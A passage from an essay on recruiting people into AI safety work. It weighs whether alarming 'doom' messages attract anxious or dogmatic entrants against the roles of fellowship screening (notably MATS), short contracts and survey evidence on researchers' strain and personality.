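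Fear might bring Carol back to the hard part, but it might also make being stuck more painful. Wentworth doesn't propose frightening anyone. He wants recruits with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physicist a few years past the doctorate, because in his experience such people quickly see ways to begin. He blames the field's weakness mainly on recruitment through student clubs of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Those clubs rarely present AI safety as just an interesting puzzle, so if he is right about them, many people who knew the stakes also drifted away from the hard part.

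His diagnosis is disputed. One later reviewer said he was wrong about the technical background of researchers in the MATS fellowship, and that much of what he calls searching under the streetlight is a sensible choice of problems that people can make progress on. Another found much of the post insightful but thought people with good enough research taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the big problem. On that view, people who enter the field out of curiosity may be what a young science needs, as Benson-Tilsen also argues.

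Too much alarm can also cause drift. A commenter under *The Field of AI Alignment* recalled that MIRI had pioneered theoretical work on the core problems and then, in effect, declared defeat, which led many people to conclude that any such approach was doomed. If the commenter is right, a very pessimistic message from Soares's own organisation steered researchers away from the work it considered most important.

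A message can warn of serious danger without suggesting that the work is hopeless. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a humanities graduate, became absorbed in the subject in 2023 after coming across a warning from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning. She told Shapira (2026), in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*, that she went on to work in communications at the UK government's AI Security Institute. She has also written against spreading the idea that the situation is hopeless.

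The deadline also creates a problem for the argument about drift. Wentworth says he has found no substitute for years of technical study, while Zabel's list favours research that pays off quickly. Someone who hears in December that 2027 may be the last year that matters doesn't have time to become a physicist. Unless she already is one, she will have to look for quick results, often the kind Wentworth complains about. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* makes the related point that strategies that take a long time to pay off are most valuable if timelines are longer. So Wentworth and Rodriguez, who both want people to face the real danger, would often give the same newcomer opposite advice.

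Recruiters can also invite highly skilled people to work on hard problems without frightening them. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* advertised a new institute for mathematicians, founded by Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman. The institute hoped to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and to grow to between 30 and 100 by September. The blog suggested it to mathematicians wondering what AI had left for them to do, and described the work as novel, important, and beyond what AI could automate. If the mathematicians it hires are still working on problems central to alignment in a few years, that will be evidence against the idea that people need to be alarmed to stay focused on such problems.

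### Motivation and stress from the same source

Some people in the field doubt that a recruiter could give people the motivation that comes with alarm without the distress, arguing that both have the same cause. Someone who believes that the stakes are enormous and that too few people are helping has a reason to change careers and work hard, and the same belief keeps her awake at night. If a gentler message eased her worry by making the danger seem smaller, it could also make her less likely to apply.

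An ambulance dispatcher has a similar problem. Her calls are stressful for the same reason that they matter, and a manager who told her that most of them were trivial might calm her but also make her careless. Shorter shifts would reduce her stress without changing what she believes about the calls. So the common-cause argument is a good argument against playing down the danger, but a weak one against rest, support or better management. It also doesn't imply that motivation keeps rising with fear, and beyond some point people may give up or freeze.

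Rodriguez told people how bad things could get, how soon it might happen and what they had to do before Christmas. A recruiter could also keep only the first of these, on the theory that high stakes give people a reason to join while the deadline and the demand cause much of the strain. In a May 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, presented by Zershaaneh Qureshi, the guest took seriously the chance that AI would automate its own development within a few years. He sketched three timelines, from a couple of years to a few decades, and discussed what each would mean for a career. A listener could come away believing the stakes are very high without feeling she had to resign that week.

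That works for a recruiter who is unsure how much time is left, but not for one who believes in the deadline, because the date is then among the most useful things she could tell anyone. Suppose Rodriguez thinks 2027 could be the last year in which people can make a difference, and she is talking to a malaria researcher whose current trial ends in 2029. If she tells him only that AI is a very serious problem, he may sensibly decide to finish the trial and then switch. She would have withheld the one belief that could have changed his decision, which is the kind of softening Soares objects to.

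She can still be honest about her doubt. Rodriguez said "might" and allowed that there could be more time. In November 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, his weekly newsletter, agreed that there was a substantial risk of passing the point of no return in 2027, but warned readers not to treat such predictions as assurances. He told them to prepare both for a chaotic 2027 and for reaching 2029 with things looking mostly normal. The malaria researcher could prepare for both by, for example, handing the trial to a colleague while keeping open the possibility of going back.

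Recruiters can more easily stop demanding that people act than stop saying how little time may be left. A recruiter can tell people that there may be only a year left, explain why she thinks so and leave the decision to them. Rodriguez had more or less done that for years when people asked her what to do. By late 2026 she thought staying neutral misrepresented her beliefs, because she no longer saw much uncertainty about the most important thing to work on. For someone in her position, a message without any pressure would hide her opinion about what the listener ought to do, but she could still state it as her opinion and accept a refusal.

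## The view that screening and working conditions matter more than the message

Some people think the debate about doom framing focuses on the wrong stage. They accept that a recruiter's message affects who applies to a programme, but someone else usually chooses among the applicants, and working conditions then determine which of the people chosen do well and stay.

Ryan Kidd, co-director of the research fellowship MATS, argues for screening in *AI safety undervalues founders*. If outreach attracts many weak candidates, he says, the field can hold them to high standards when they apply for research grants or for later programmes such as MATS. As a last resort, funders could slow the field's growth by giving out less money. He also doubts that growth must lower the average quality of research, since most smart people don't yet work on AI safety, and he thinks a larger field would achieve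 more even if the average fell. But Kidd is writing about ability, and a programme that reliably spots weak programmers may still miss applicants who are frightened or dogmatic.

### How few people get in

MATS places about 120 fellows at a time with experienced researchers who mentor them. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of an unsigned set of working analyses from May 2026, reports that 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 round and 126 (5.7%) received offers. A language model first removed about a tenth of the applicants for falling clearly short. MATS then cut another 1,187 based on scores for skill and experience, which were also graded by language models. Mentors considered the remaining 804 and put 189 on their ranked lists, and 63 of those ended up on a waiting list.

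The programme used to be easier to enter. Kidd once put the acceptance rate at about 15%, and said that even then many of the people MATS rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers with no better options. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, completed applications have since risen from 878 to 2,210 over three rounds. More frightening videos might explain some of that rise, but so might better AI products or a better-known fellowship.

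Other programmes are at least as selective. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Żurek reports from her unpublished research that many technical fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Even so, she expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026, roughly twice the whole workforce in the 2025 count. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a fellowship may last a couple of months and the same person can do more than one.

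### What a screen does to two pools

An invented example shows how much screening can do. A doom message brings in 1,000 applicants, of whom 40% are urgency-driven and the rest curious. A technical message brings in 500, of whom 20% are urgency-driven. The same programme screens both groups and admits 5% of the curious applicants and 2.5% of the urgency-driven ones.

| | Curious applicants | Urgency-driven applicants | Curious entrants | Urgency-driven entrants | Urgency-driven share of entrants |
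|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doom message | 600 | 400 | 30 | 10 | 25% |
| Technical message | 400 | 100 | 20 | 2.5 | 11% |

The screen improves both groups. Among people who answered the doom message, there were two urgency-driven applicants for every three curious ones, and among those admitted there is one for every three. With the technical message, one for every four becomes one for every eight. In other words, the screen halves the odds in both groups:

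odds among entrants = odds among applicants × (urgency-driven pass rate ÷ curious pass rate)

Because the last term is the same for both messages, it cancels when we compare them. The odds of an entrant being urgency-driven are about 2.7 times as high with the doom message, the same ratio as among applicants. To bring the doom group down to the technical group's 11%, the programme would have to admit urgency-driven applicants at less than a fifth of the rate for curious ones.

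The doom message also produces 10 more curious entrants, so which message is better depends partly on whether the programme can take everyone who passes. If it has only 20 places and fills them at random from those who pass, the doom message gives it 15 curious fellows and 5 urgency-driven ones, while the technical message gives it about 18 and 2. With fixed places, the technical message is better unless urgency-driven people are just as useful as curious ones.

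If the programme can grow, the doom message brings in 10 more curious fellows and 7.5 more urgency-driven ones. The programme is better off even if the extra urgency-driven fellows achieve nothing. It is worse off only if each of them does, on balance, more than 1.3 times as much harm as a curious fellow does good. An unsuitable fellow mostly wastes a mentor's time, though a reckless one in a policy job could do more damage.

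Real programmes differ in whether more good applicants would lead to more admissions. MATS had 63 people on its waiting list, so it could probably have filled more places than it had. But Żurek found that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, so a few more good applicants could fill their empty places. A larger pool also makes selection harder. She points out that some fellowships receive thousands of applications per round, which leaves reviewers very little time for each. If the doom message doubles the number of applications, screening may get worse, and the assumption that both groups face the same pass rates would no longer hold.

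People can also reapply or apply elsewhere. If a curious person applies to three programmes and has a 5% chance at each, she has about a 14% chance of getting into at least one. An urgency-driven person who applies to ten, with a 2.5% chance at each, has about a 22% chance. This calculation treats the decisions as independent, which they aren't, since the same weak reference will hurt someone everywhere. Still, someone who thinks there is very little time left has more reason to send ten applications.

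Actual applicants do not fall into two types, because an engineer can love the technical problems and also believe she has three years to solve them. The balance between these motives may change after a bad week of news. Nobody has measured how either group fares in selection, so the 5% and 2.5% are only illustrative. Urgency-driven applicants might even pass more often if alarm had led them to spend a year preparing.

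### What the screens look for

In the summer 2026 round, MATS scored applicants for empirical research on research skills (50%), technical execution (35%) and soft skills (15%). Technical execution meant machine-learning engineering, software engineering and mathematics. Depending on the mentor, applicants may also face interviews, coding assessments, work tests or writing samples, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. MATS has also used reference checks, but it lists no measure of anxiety or haste.

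A personality questionnaire would be an unreliable way to screen candidates, because people who badly want a place have a reason to describe themselves as calm. An interviewer might notice that a candidate was in a hurry, but might also admire it.

MATS does try to assess motive, by asking applicants to rank a set of AI risks and scoring how closely their order matches a reference list. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors put 15.1% of the best-matching fifth of applicants on their lists, against 3.8% of the worst-matching fifth. Most of that gap arose before mentors saw the applications, because low scorers were less likely to reach that stage. People who know the field well may simply match the reference list more closely and submit better applications. By comparison, the number of kinds of AI safety activity an applicant had done predicted almost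 nothing.

This tests agreement, so it could let dogmatic people through. Someone who has absorbed the field's opinions without examining them can match the list perfectly, while a sceptic with good reasons for a different order loses points. It might also favour people driven by urgency, if worry has led them to read a lot about the risks. To test for dogmatism, a programme could instead give applicants strong evidence against their own ranking and see how they respond.

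MATS isn't trying to keep alarmed people out, either. In an older description of the ideal applicant, Kidd asked for strong motivation to work on alignment, particularly to reduce the risk of global catastrophe. The 2026 analysis mentions an internal memo that calls for more filtering on commitment to AI safety. Some people in the field have the opposite complaint from critics of doom framing. They say many recent fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten human survival. If they are right, the demand for technical skill has affected who gets in more than frightening messages have.

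MATS's test of research taste, the ability to tell which research questions are promising, may be the closest thing to a test of curiosity. About 400 applicants took it. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that adding the first part of the test to the combined score improved predictions of whom mentors would rank more than adding any other measure did. However, the improvement was small and could have been chance. Good research taste also doesn't rule out being in a great hurry for answers.

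Passing a screen is also different from doing well afterwards. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared applications with mentors' later ratings of fellows' skill, execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. In three rounds of 55 to 67 fellows each, application information explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in those ratings. Applicants who got in tended to have higher coding test scores, but among fellows those scores had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings.

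Those results probably make the screen look worse than it is, because mentors rate only the people who got in. Similarly, height is a poor guide to who scores most in a professional basketball league because nearly all the players are tall. In its analysis, MATS concludes that applications are good for ruling out people who are unlikely to succeed, but that fine distinctions among the best applicants are largely guesswork.

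Mentors' average ratings of MATS fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four rounds, even as MATS changed how it selected people. MATS (2026) interprets this as evidence that the applicant pool limits the quality of fellows more than the scoring method does. Mentors may have been grading each fellow against others they had recently met, which would keep the average steady even if the quality of fellows changed. But if MATS is right, screening is less able to make up for a bad message, and the people who write the messages have more influence than Kidd's argument suggests. Screening also cannot select curious researchers who are put off by a doom video and never apply.

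### What employers want

In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. He found that organisations were short of senior people who could supervise newcomers. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the mentoring gets worse, so employers looked for people who could work almost unsupervised from the start. This helps explain why safety organisations, according to 80,000 Hours, have money but can't find the right people, while hundreds of applicants can't find a job.

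Employers put the most trust in having worked with a candidate themselves, or in hearing from a trusted colleague who had. They gave less weight to degrees, interviews and even publications. Working with someone is more likely to reveal dogmatism or haste than any application form. After three months with someone, a mentor will know whether she gives up a favourite idea when the experiment goes against it, and whether she skips checks to finish sooner. Some employers considered even three months too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision.

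Policy employers also wanted people who could build relationships with opponents, accept partial wins and put up with frustrating processes. An ideological entrant would probably find all of that hard, even if she understood the technical arguments well.

However, a small group of like-minded people who vouch for one another's protégés may mistake agreement for good judgement. Screening by personal recommendation would then strengthen the sorting by belief that critics of doom framing complain about. It also does little for a newcomer who has just watched a video and knows nobody in the field.

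Most newcomers are junior, and the market for junior people may shrink. Teichman's interviewees expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years, as AI took over more of the routine work and experienced engineers checked it. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* covered 69 open roles at AI safety organisations, 11 of which listed a minimum number of years of experience. The median minimum was four years. This sample is too small to establish much, but it fits what Teichman heard.

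### Strain from short contracts and scarce jobs

Someone who gets into the field may still have to compete repeatedly to stay in it. MATS ran its autumn 2026 programme for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December. Fellows who want to continue must apply for an extension, which normally lasts six months, and can later apply for another six. A fellow who succeeded every time would have passed three rounds of selection, including admission, and would be looking for a job by about the end of 2027.

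Other programmes are also brief. Pivotal's research fellowship in London lasts nine weeks, with up to six months of further funding for strong projects. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, for people interested in AI policy, lasts three months. OpenAI scheduled its safety fellowship to last just under five months.

About 26% of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. Mentors put 15.2% of these returning applicants on their lists, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants, so it seems that reapplying helps, or at least that the people who reapply are stronger. Still, more than four in five returning applicants were not on any mentor's list.

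Successful fellows sometimes go on to do another fellowship. Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers the careers of more than 600 alumni of fellowships meant to lead to jobs, and reports that about a fifth had done more than one such fellowship. The true figure may be higher, because Clay relied on LinkedIn profiles, where people are less likely to mention junior programmes. A second fellowship can be a sensible step, for example from general research into policy, but people can also do one because no job is available.

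These conditions could make almost anyone anxious. A fellow on a ten-week contract may have to find a project, impress a mentor and prepare her next application at the same time, perhaps in a city she has just moved to. She has good reason to work through the weekend and to pick a project that will show results quickly. She faces these pressures whether a doom video or a course on interpretability brought her in. Early-career academics face similar insecurity and also report a lot of strain, though few of them expect their subject to cause human extinction.

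This argument would also explain some of the narrowing of curiosity that Benson-Tilsen blames on urgency. A researcher who must produce something presentable in ten weeks has little time to play with ideas, regardless of when she expects advanced AI to arrive.

The insecurity is milder than in many other professions with short contracts. About 80% of MATS fellows who apply for an extension get one, which pays $7,680 a month. Żurek reports MATS's claim that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work in AI safety, but cautions that MATS is prestigious and may place people better than most fellowships do. "Working in AI safety" can also include another temporary position, and no known census counts how many people in the field have permanent jobs.

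To test the labour-market argument, researchers could follow fellows as they moved into permanent posts. If job insecurity causes the strain, the strain should ease after the move, even if the fellows' p(doom) stays the same. Researchers would also need to know how anxious the fellows were before they applied, since an anxious person may find repeated selection much harder than a calm one. In that case, both the message and the insecure contract would contribute to the strain.

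Even if short contracts cause most of the strain, beliefs about doom among the people who fund and run the field may be part of the reason those contracts are short. A funder who expects the decisive period to be over by 2028 has little reason to pay for a five-year post, and a fellowship that hopes to get people into useful work quickly has a reason to keep its programme brief. A calmer recruitment video would not change this, but a funder who thought there might be ten years left could offer longer jobs.

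## Are people in AI safety unusually anxious, and did they arrive that way?

People who work on AI safety and similar problems report a lot of strain. It is harder to say whether they report more than people in other demanding jobs, and harder still to say whether they were anxious before they joined. Surveys of strain measure how people feel about their work now, and someone who is anxious now may have been anxious long before joining. Personality questionnaires measure what people are usually like, which is closer to what they were like on arrival, but the two most relevant ones are several years old and have conflicting results on anxiety.

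### The 2026 strain survey

The best recent figures come from a survey that Spencer Greenberg's team ran for his interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The respondents all worked on what he called high-impact causes, which were AI safety, other extinction risks, factory farming and building the effective altruism movement. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out partway through. Rodriguez (2026), summarising the interview, put the total at about 80. Respondents were typically aged 25 to 45, with less than ten years in their field.

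The team asked people which of a list of psychological challenges they faced in this work. The median respondent chose six. The most common was trouble switching off after work (68%), followed by imposter syndrome (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). Fewer reported loneliness or isolation (32%), depression or hopelessness (29%), relationship difficulties connected to their work (28%) and fear of their own or other people's death (22%).

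About half (52%) said these challenges harmed their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving. Yet very few appeared to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. Luisa Rodriguez was surprised and asked whether the questionnaires for those disorders had missed something. Greenberg replied that each disorder is a particular pattern, and that people can struggle badly without fitting either.

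The most common of the nine complaints are about overwork and self-doubt. The least common is fear of death, which is the closest to the content of a doom message. When the team asked people to describe their difficulties in their own words, only about 9% mentioned death. If frightening messages had drawn many people terrified of extinction into these fields, one might expect more respondents to mention that fear.

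That inference is weaker than it looks, because the survey's respondents worked on several causes. Someone who campaigns against factory farming has no particular reason to fear that the problem she works on will kill her. If half the respondents worked on extinction risks, and everyone who reported a fear of death was in that half, the rate in that half would be 44%. Fear can also lead to overwork. One respondent wrote that because the need is effectively unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough". A person who expects a catastrophe within a few years could easily feel the same way.

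Some respondents said they became less anxious once they started doing something about the problem, and a couple complained that the survey had no option for people whose mental health had improved. Greenberg compared the improvement to behavioural activation, a treatment for depression in which people return to activities they used to value, even if they expect to get nothing out of them. They usually enjoy the activities more than they predicted.

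### Who answers a survey about strain

People who are struggling may be more willing than others to answer questions about it. Suppose 1,000 people receive the survey and 300 of them are struggling. If 15% of those 300 reply but only 5% of the other 700 do, the team gets 45 replies from people who are struggling and 35 from people who aren't. Struggling people would then make up 56% of respondents but only 30% of the people who received the survey.

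The survey could also have undercounted anxious people. Overworked people may not have had time to answer it, and people who burned out and left the field were unlikely to receive it. Nobody knows which bias was larger, so the true rate of anxiety could be well above or well below 54%.

Even a random sample of 80 people would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so imposter syndrome, burnout, guilt and anxiety are too close to rank. The median of six challenges depends on how many the team listed and how finely it divided them. Someone who is exhausted, can't relax and feels bad about resting could choose three items for what is more or less one problem.

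The survey still usefully shows that dozens of people in these fields find the work hard in similar ways, and that a good number have thought about leaving because of it. It cannot show how common this is in AI safety or, without a comparison group, whether the rate is unusual.

### Compared with early-career academics

Strain like this may be normal among ambitious young people in competitive jobs. Early-career academics, for example, also tend to work long hours on problems that never end and worry about whether they are clever enough.

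The journal Nature surveyed 6,320 doctoral students in 2019 and, separately, about 7,600 postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after their doctorates). Smaller studies covered imposter syndrome among 302 Australian doctoral students and loneliness among 222 doctoral researchers around Berlin. A meta-analysis of anxiety and depression pools the results of many earlier studies of doctoral students.

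| | 2026 strain survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Work and rest | 68% had trouble switching off | 78% of doctoral students put work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% reported it | 42% had frequent imposter thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% reported anxiety or worry | 17% had clinically significant symptoms |
| Depression | 29% reported depression or hopelessness | 24% had clinically significant symptoms |
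| Loneliness | 32% reported loneliness or isolation | 24% were severely or very severely lonely |
| Leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdocs had considered leaving over work-related mental health |

Almost none of these rows are directly comparable. Greenberg's respondents, who work in high-impact causes, only had to say that they experienced anxiety or worry in their work, while the doctoral students had to report enough symptoms to pass a clinical threshold. The threefold difference between their anxiety figures therefore doesn't show that Greenberg's respondents are three times as anxious. A closer match for the students' 17% is Greenberg's finding that very few respondents seemed to have a clinical disorder. On that comparison, his respondents look healthier than the students.

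The figures on leaving differ in the other direction. Greenberg's 45% includes people who had only thought about working less, while Nature's 51% includes only postdocs who had thought about leaving altogether for one particular reason. So the postdocs were probably worse off than the six-point gap suggests. The Berlin researchers answered during the pandemic, when many people were lonely.

The figures give no good reason to think that people in these causes are under more strain than young academics. That isn't very reassuring, because academia is notorious for poor mental health. Some people argue that if people in AI safety are just as strained, the subject itself must be adding to the strain, because their field is well funded while academics face low pay, insecure jobs and a glut of people with doctorates. But this assumes that AI safety jobs are secure, and many are not.

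Similar rates of anxiety don't imply similar causes. A better comparison group would be conservation biologists or climate scientists, who also work on a problem that is going badly and that they think too few people take seriously. If they were as anxious as AI safety researchers, the weight of the subject would be a likelier explanation than anything specific to warnings about AI. Someone could also compare researchers at the same AI company who study a model's inner workings because they enjoy it with those who do so to prevent extinction. The two groups would have similar contracts and differ mainly in why they came.

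### How strain builds up

The therapists Rodriguez consulted mostly treat people working on existential risks. They say the early excitement can give way to a mild but permanent state of emergency, in which patients compulsively check the news and social media and feel they can't slow down. Over time the stress turns into burnout, often in cycles of intense work followed by collapse. One survey respondent described swinging between frantic work and being "deeply burnt out and procrastinating". Some patients later lose hope when they realise the problem is harder than they had thought.

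Other people can make the anxiety worse. Patients told the therapists that friends and relatives saw them as alarmist or thought they had joined a cult. Patients also fell out with people who shared their worries. Two friends who disagree about whether it is acceptable to do safety work at a leading AI company may each believe the other is making a catastrophe more likely, which makes it hard to stay friends. Greenberg, who lives in New York, said he had been shocked on visits to the Bay Area to find social events where every conversation was about AI.

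He also explained how following the news so closely might keep people frightened. Repeated exposure usually reduces fear, but a friend of his flies regularly and is still terrified of flying. The friend studies the weather reports before every trip and cancels if the forecast looks doubtful, so he learns from each safe landing only that flying is safe for people who study the weather reports. Someone who reads every post about AI may similarly learn that she is all right as long as she keeps reading. Rodriguez pointed out that flying is safe and AI may not be, but reading every post doesn't make AI any safer.

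If the strain develops that way, it comes largely from exposure, and it could wear down people who were calm when they arrived. But therapists see only people who seek help, usually after the trouble has started. A patient who says AI made her anxious may be right, or she may have been anxious already and begun to worry about AI.

A psychotherapist who works with people in AI safety has described several patients, with identifying details changed. Bella was already an anxious person when she became interested in AI safety. Not knowing whether there was one year left or five made her more anxious, and so did a therapist who treated her fear as irrational. Dmitry, an undergraduate, worked harder than he ever had, neglected the rest of his life and burned out without understanding what had happened to him. Ezra, a recent graduate, applied to several organisations, but they all turned him down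 and he took a job outside the field.

Bella, Dmitry and Ezra might have looked like the same kind of person to a researcher who surveyed them at their lowest points, but only Bella arrived anxious. Dmitry's trouble started with the work, and Ezra left before any survey of the workforce could count him. These cases show that all three routes are possible, but not how common each one is.

### Two personality surveys that disagree

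A personality questionnaire can give a slightly better indication of what people were like when they entered AI safety, because traits such as neuroticism tend to stay fairly stable through adult life.

The survey most directly about AI safety came from the software company AE Studio. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reported on about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through posts on LessWrong. Most were under 30, and men outnumbered women by about nine to one. About 18% led or helped lead an alignment organisation.

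The respondents scored significantly higher than a general-population sample on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the largest gap in neuroticism. Berg and colleagues suggested that sensitivity to negative emotion may be part of why people become interested in AI safety. That would be a selection effect, and it is the closest thing to direct support for the view that the field attracts anxious people.

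The comparison sample is a weak point. It appears to come from *Evaluating the complete (44-item), short (20-item) and ultra-short (10-item) versions*, in which Mastrascusa, Antunes and colleagues (2023) tested a personality questionnaire on 3,565 Brazilian adults. They recruited participants through social media and university mailing lists in late 2020 and reported that 71.5% were women.

The alignment researchers looked more anxious than the Brazilians, even though two of these differences should have made them look calmer. The researchers were mostly male, and women tend to score higher than men on neuroticism. The Brazilians also answered during a pandemic, which should have raised their average.

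The scale may also be a problem. Mastrascusa and colleagues had people answer from 1 to 5, but their table of typical scores runs from 0 to 5, so it isn't clear what an average neuroticism of 2.0 means. Berg and colleagues used scores that started at zero. A mismatch between the two scales could make the alignment researchers appear higher on nearly every trait, and they did score higher on four of the five. People high in neuroticism also tend to be slightly lower in conscientiousness, so a group well above average on both is unusual. This doesn't prove there was a mistake, but it is a reason to check before relying heavily on the result.

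Some of the 125 respondents may also not have been alignment researchers. AE Studio had promised to donate $40 for each eligible respondent, and one person commented under its write-up, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, that they had filled in the alignment survey but weren't sure they had done enough to count as an alignment researcher. They wanted the money to go to AI Safety Camp, a training programme whose funding was in doubt. AI Safety Camp received $1,480 of the $3,720 in donations that AE Studio listed, although only seven respondents had said they were involved with it.

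AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. The same commenter had also compared people who had published a paper with people who hadn't. Around 55% of the published researchers supported pausing AI development, compared with 75% of the others, but the two groups' answers about personality hardly seemed to differ. So including some newcomers may have distorted the political results without much affecting the neuroticism figure.

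The 2018 EA Survey, a questionnaire for people involved in effective altruism, suggests the opposite. About 1,500 people rated from 1 to 7 how well two descriptions fitted them, "anxious, easily upset" and "calm, emotionally stable". The analysts compared their ratings with population norms for people of the same age and sex.

Men in the survey scored lower on neuroticism than other men their age, by 0.39 standard deviations for those aged 21 to 30 and 0.37 for those aged 31 to 40. If scores follow a bell curve, the average man in the younger group scored lower than about 65% of men his age. The analysts reported no such gap for women. They noted that people had often predicted the opposite result.

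The same survey asked which causes deserved priority, and the analysts compared the personalities of people who favoured AI and other existential risks with those of people who favoured problems such as global poverty. If worry about extinction mainly attracts anxious people, the first group should have been more neurotic. After adjusting for age and sex, the analysts found differences in some traits but no clear difference in neuroticism. A single survey could miss a small difference, though, and some people in effective altruism may have come to favour AI after joining for another reason.

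Both surveys suggest that these communities attract curious people, whatever those people feel about the end of the world. AE Studio's alignment researchers were high in openness. The EA Survey found no clear difference in openness, but its respondents averaged 4.35 out of 5 on need for cognition, roughly how much someone enjoys thinking hard. That average was higher than in general population samples from the United States and Britain, and the analysts doubted that the larger share of men in their survey fully explained the difference.

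The surveys may disagree about neuroticism because they used different questionnaires, covered different communities and took place six years apart. AE Studio's separate sample of about 250 people in effective altruism also scored as more neurotic than the EA Survey's respondents, which suggests that at least part of the gap comes from how AE Studio measured neuroticism or whom it reached, rather than from anything special about alignment researchers. AE Studio included only people who spent at least five hours a week on a cause, but EA Survey respondents who volunteered for more than five hours a week were, if anything, less neurotic than the rest.

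The EA Survey had a much better comparison group, but AE Studio surveyed more AI safety researchers. Together they are weak evidence that AI safety researchers were unusually neurotic, and slightly better evidence that men in the wider community from which the field often recruited were not. AE Studio published its respondents' anonymised answers, so anyone could quickly compare them with norms for young men, which would improve on both surveys.

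Both surveys are also old. Even the 2024 respondents joined before the most popular doom videos and long before Jacob Coxon's resignation, so neither survey can show whether frightening messages have changed who joins since then.

### What the results could mean

Selection could explain the 2018 result. Working in effective altruism involves taking career risks and often living from grant to grant, which a nervous person might find intolerable. Air-traffic control is a rough parallel. The job is stressful enough to make people anxious, but nervous people may choose a different career or fail the psychological tests. If something similar happens here, the field could have calm recruits and still have a lot of strain, and the 2018 personality scores would be consistent with the 2026 strain survey.

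Attrition could produce the same scores. If men joined effective altruism with ordinary temperaments and the most anxious fifth then left, those who stayed would score about 0.35 standard deviations below other men on average, which is close to the gaps the analysts found. In practice some calm men would leave too, so the movement would have to lose more than a fifth of its men to produce the same gap, which is quite possible over several years. One of the analysts accepted that they couldn't separate the two explanations without measuring people repeatedly and tracking who dropped out.

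An exposure effect is a more plausible explanation for AE Studio's result than for the 2018 one, which it could explain only if effective altruism had made men calmer. Someone who has just had her fourth rejection may describe herself as easily upset when she would not have a year earlier, even though the question is about what she is usually like. The EA Survey report doubted that effective altruism had a large effect of this kind, but a difficult year in AI safety might.

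Newcomers may also become anxious because they overestimate their colleagues' pessimism. Berg and colleagues asked alignment researchers for their own opinions and for their guesses about other researchers' opinions. Most did not expect human-level AI within five years, but they thought that other researchers did. They also underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about making significant progress on alignment before such a system arrived. Researchers' timelines may well have shortened since 2024.

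Very few respondents to the 2026 survey seemed to have a clinical disorder. This might mean that the work rarely makes people ill, or that people who become ill stop doing it. Many of the 45% who had considered leaving may stay, but if most of those under the worst strain leave, a survey two years later could find a healthier workforce simply because they had gone.

Other people felt better once they started working on AI safety. A warning had frightened them, or they were frightened already, and having something to do made the fear more bearable. These people would look most anxious just before they joined. A programme that asked applicants in a questionnaire how they had been feeling lately would conclude that it was recruiting anxious people, even if all of them had been calm until they saw a video the previous month.

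### Measuring people before they hear the message

To help tell selection, exposure and attrition apart, universities could add a short personality questionnaire to the surveys they give new computer science students. A few years later, researchers would find out which of those students had applied to AI safety programmes, who got in and who left. If the people then working in AI safety were more anxious than their old classmates, researchers could use the records to check whether they had been more anxious from the start, had become more anxious after joining, or had stayed while calmer colleagues left.

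| Explanation | Entrants' scores before the message | Change in the same people afterwards | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Higher than their classmates' | Little | Anxious and calm people equally |
| Exposure | About the same as their classmates' | They become more anxious | Anxious and calm people equally |
| Attrition | About the same as their classmates' | Little | Mostly calm people |

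The answer could be a mixture. For instance, entrants might start slightly more anxious than their classmates and then become more anxious, and that pattern would also be visible in the records.

Few students go into AI safety, so the study would have to start with many students. If 10,000 answered the questionnaire and 1% later entered the field, the researchers would have 100 entrants to compare with everyone else. That is enough to detect a difference as large as the one among men in the 2018 survey, but the study could easily miss a difference half that size. The researchers would also have to keep in touch with people who left, and those people have the least reason to reply.

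Many students will already have heard the warning by the time they arrive at university. The researchers could ask students when they first heard it, though their memories may be poor. The researchers could also use long-running studies that recorded their members' personalities years ago, when warnings about AI were less common and so less likely to have influenced the scores. But even a large study might include only a handful of people who went on to work in AI safety.

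A fellowship could get some evidence sooner and more cheaply by also following the people it nearly accepted. People on MATS's waiting list, for example, presumably have similar skills to the fellows and have heard much the same messages. If MATS gave both groups the same questionnaire when they applied and again a year later, a larger rise in anxiety among the fellows would suggest that the work was causing it. A larger rise among those on the waiting list would suggest that rejection is harder on people than the work is.

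The student study could show that anxious people are more likely to enter AI safety, but not that doom framing is the reason. The subject might attract anxious people even when it is described calmly. Asking entrants which message they encountered first would help a little, but anxious people may also be more likely to click on frightening videos. To separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the audience, researchers would have to randomly assign people to see different messages.

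## What happens to people who change careers in a hurry

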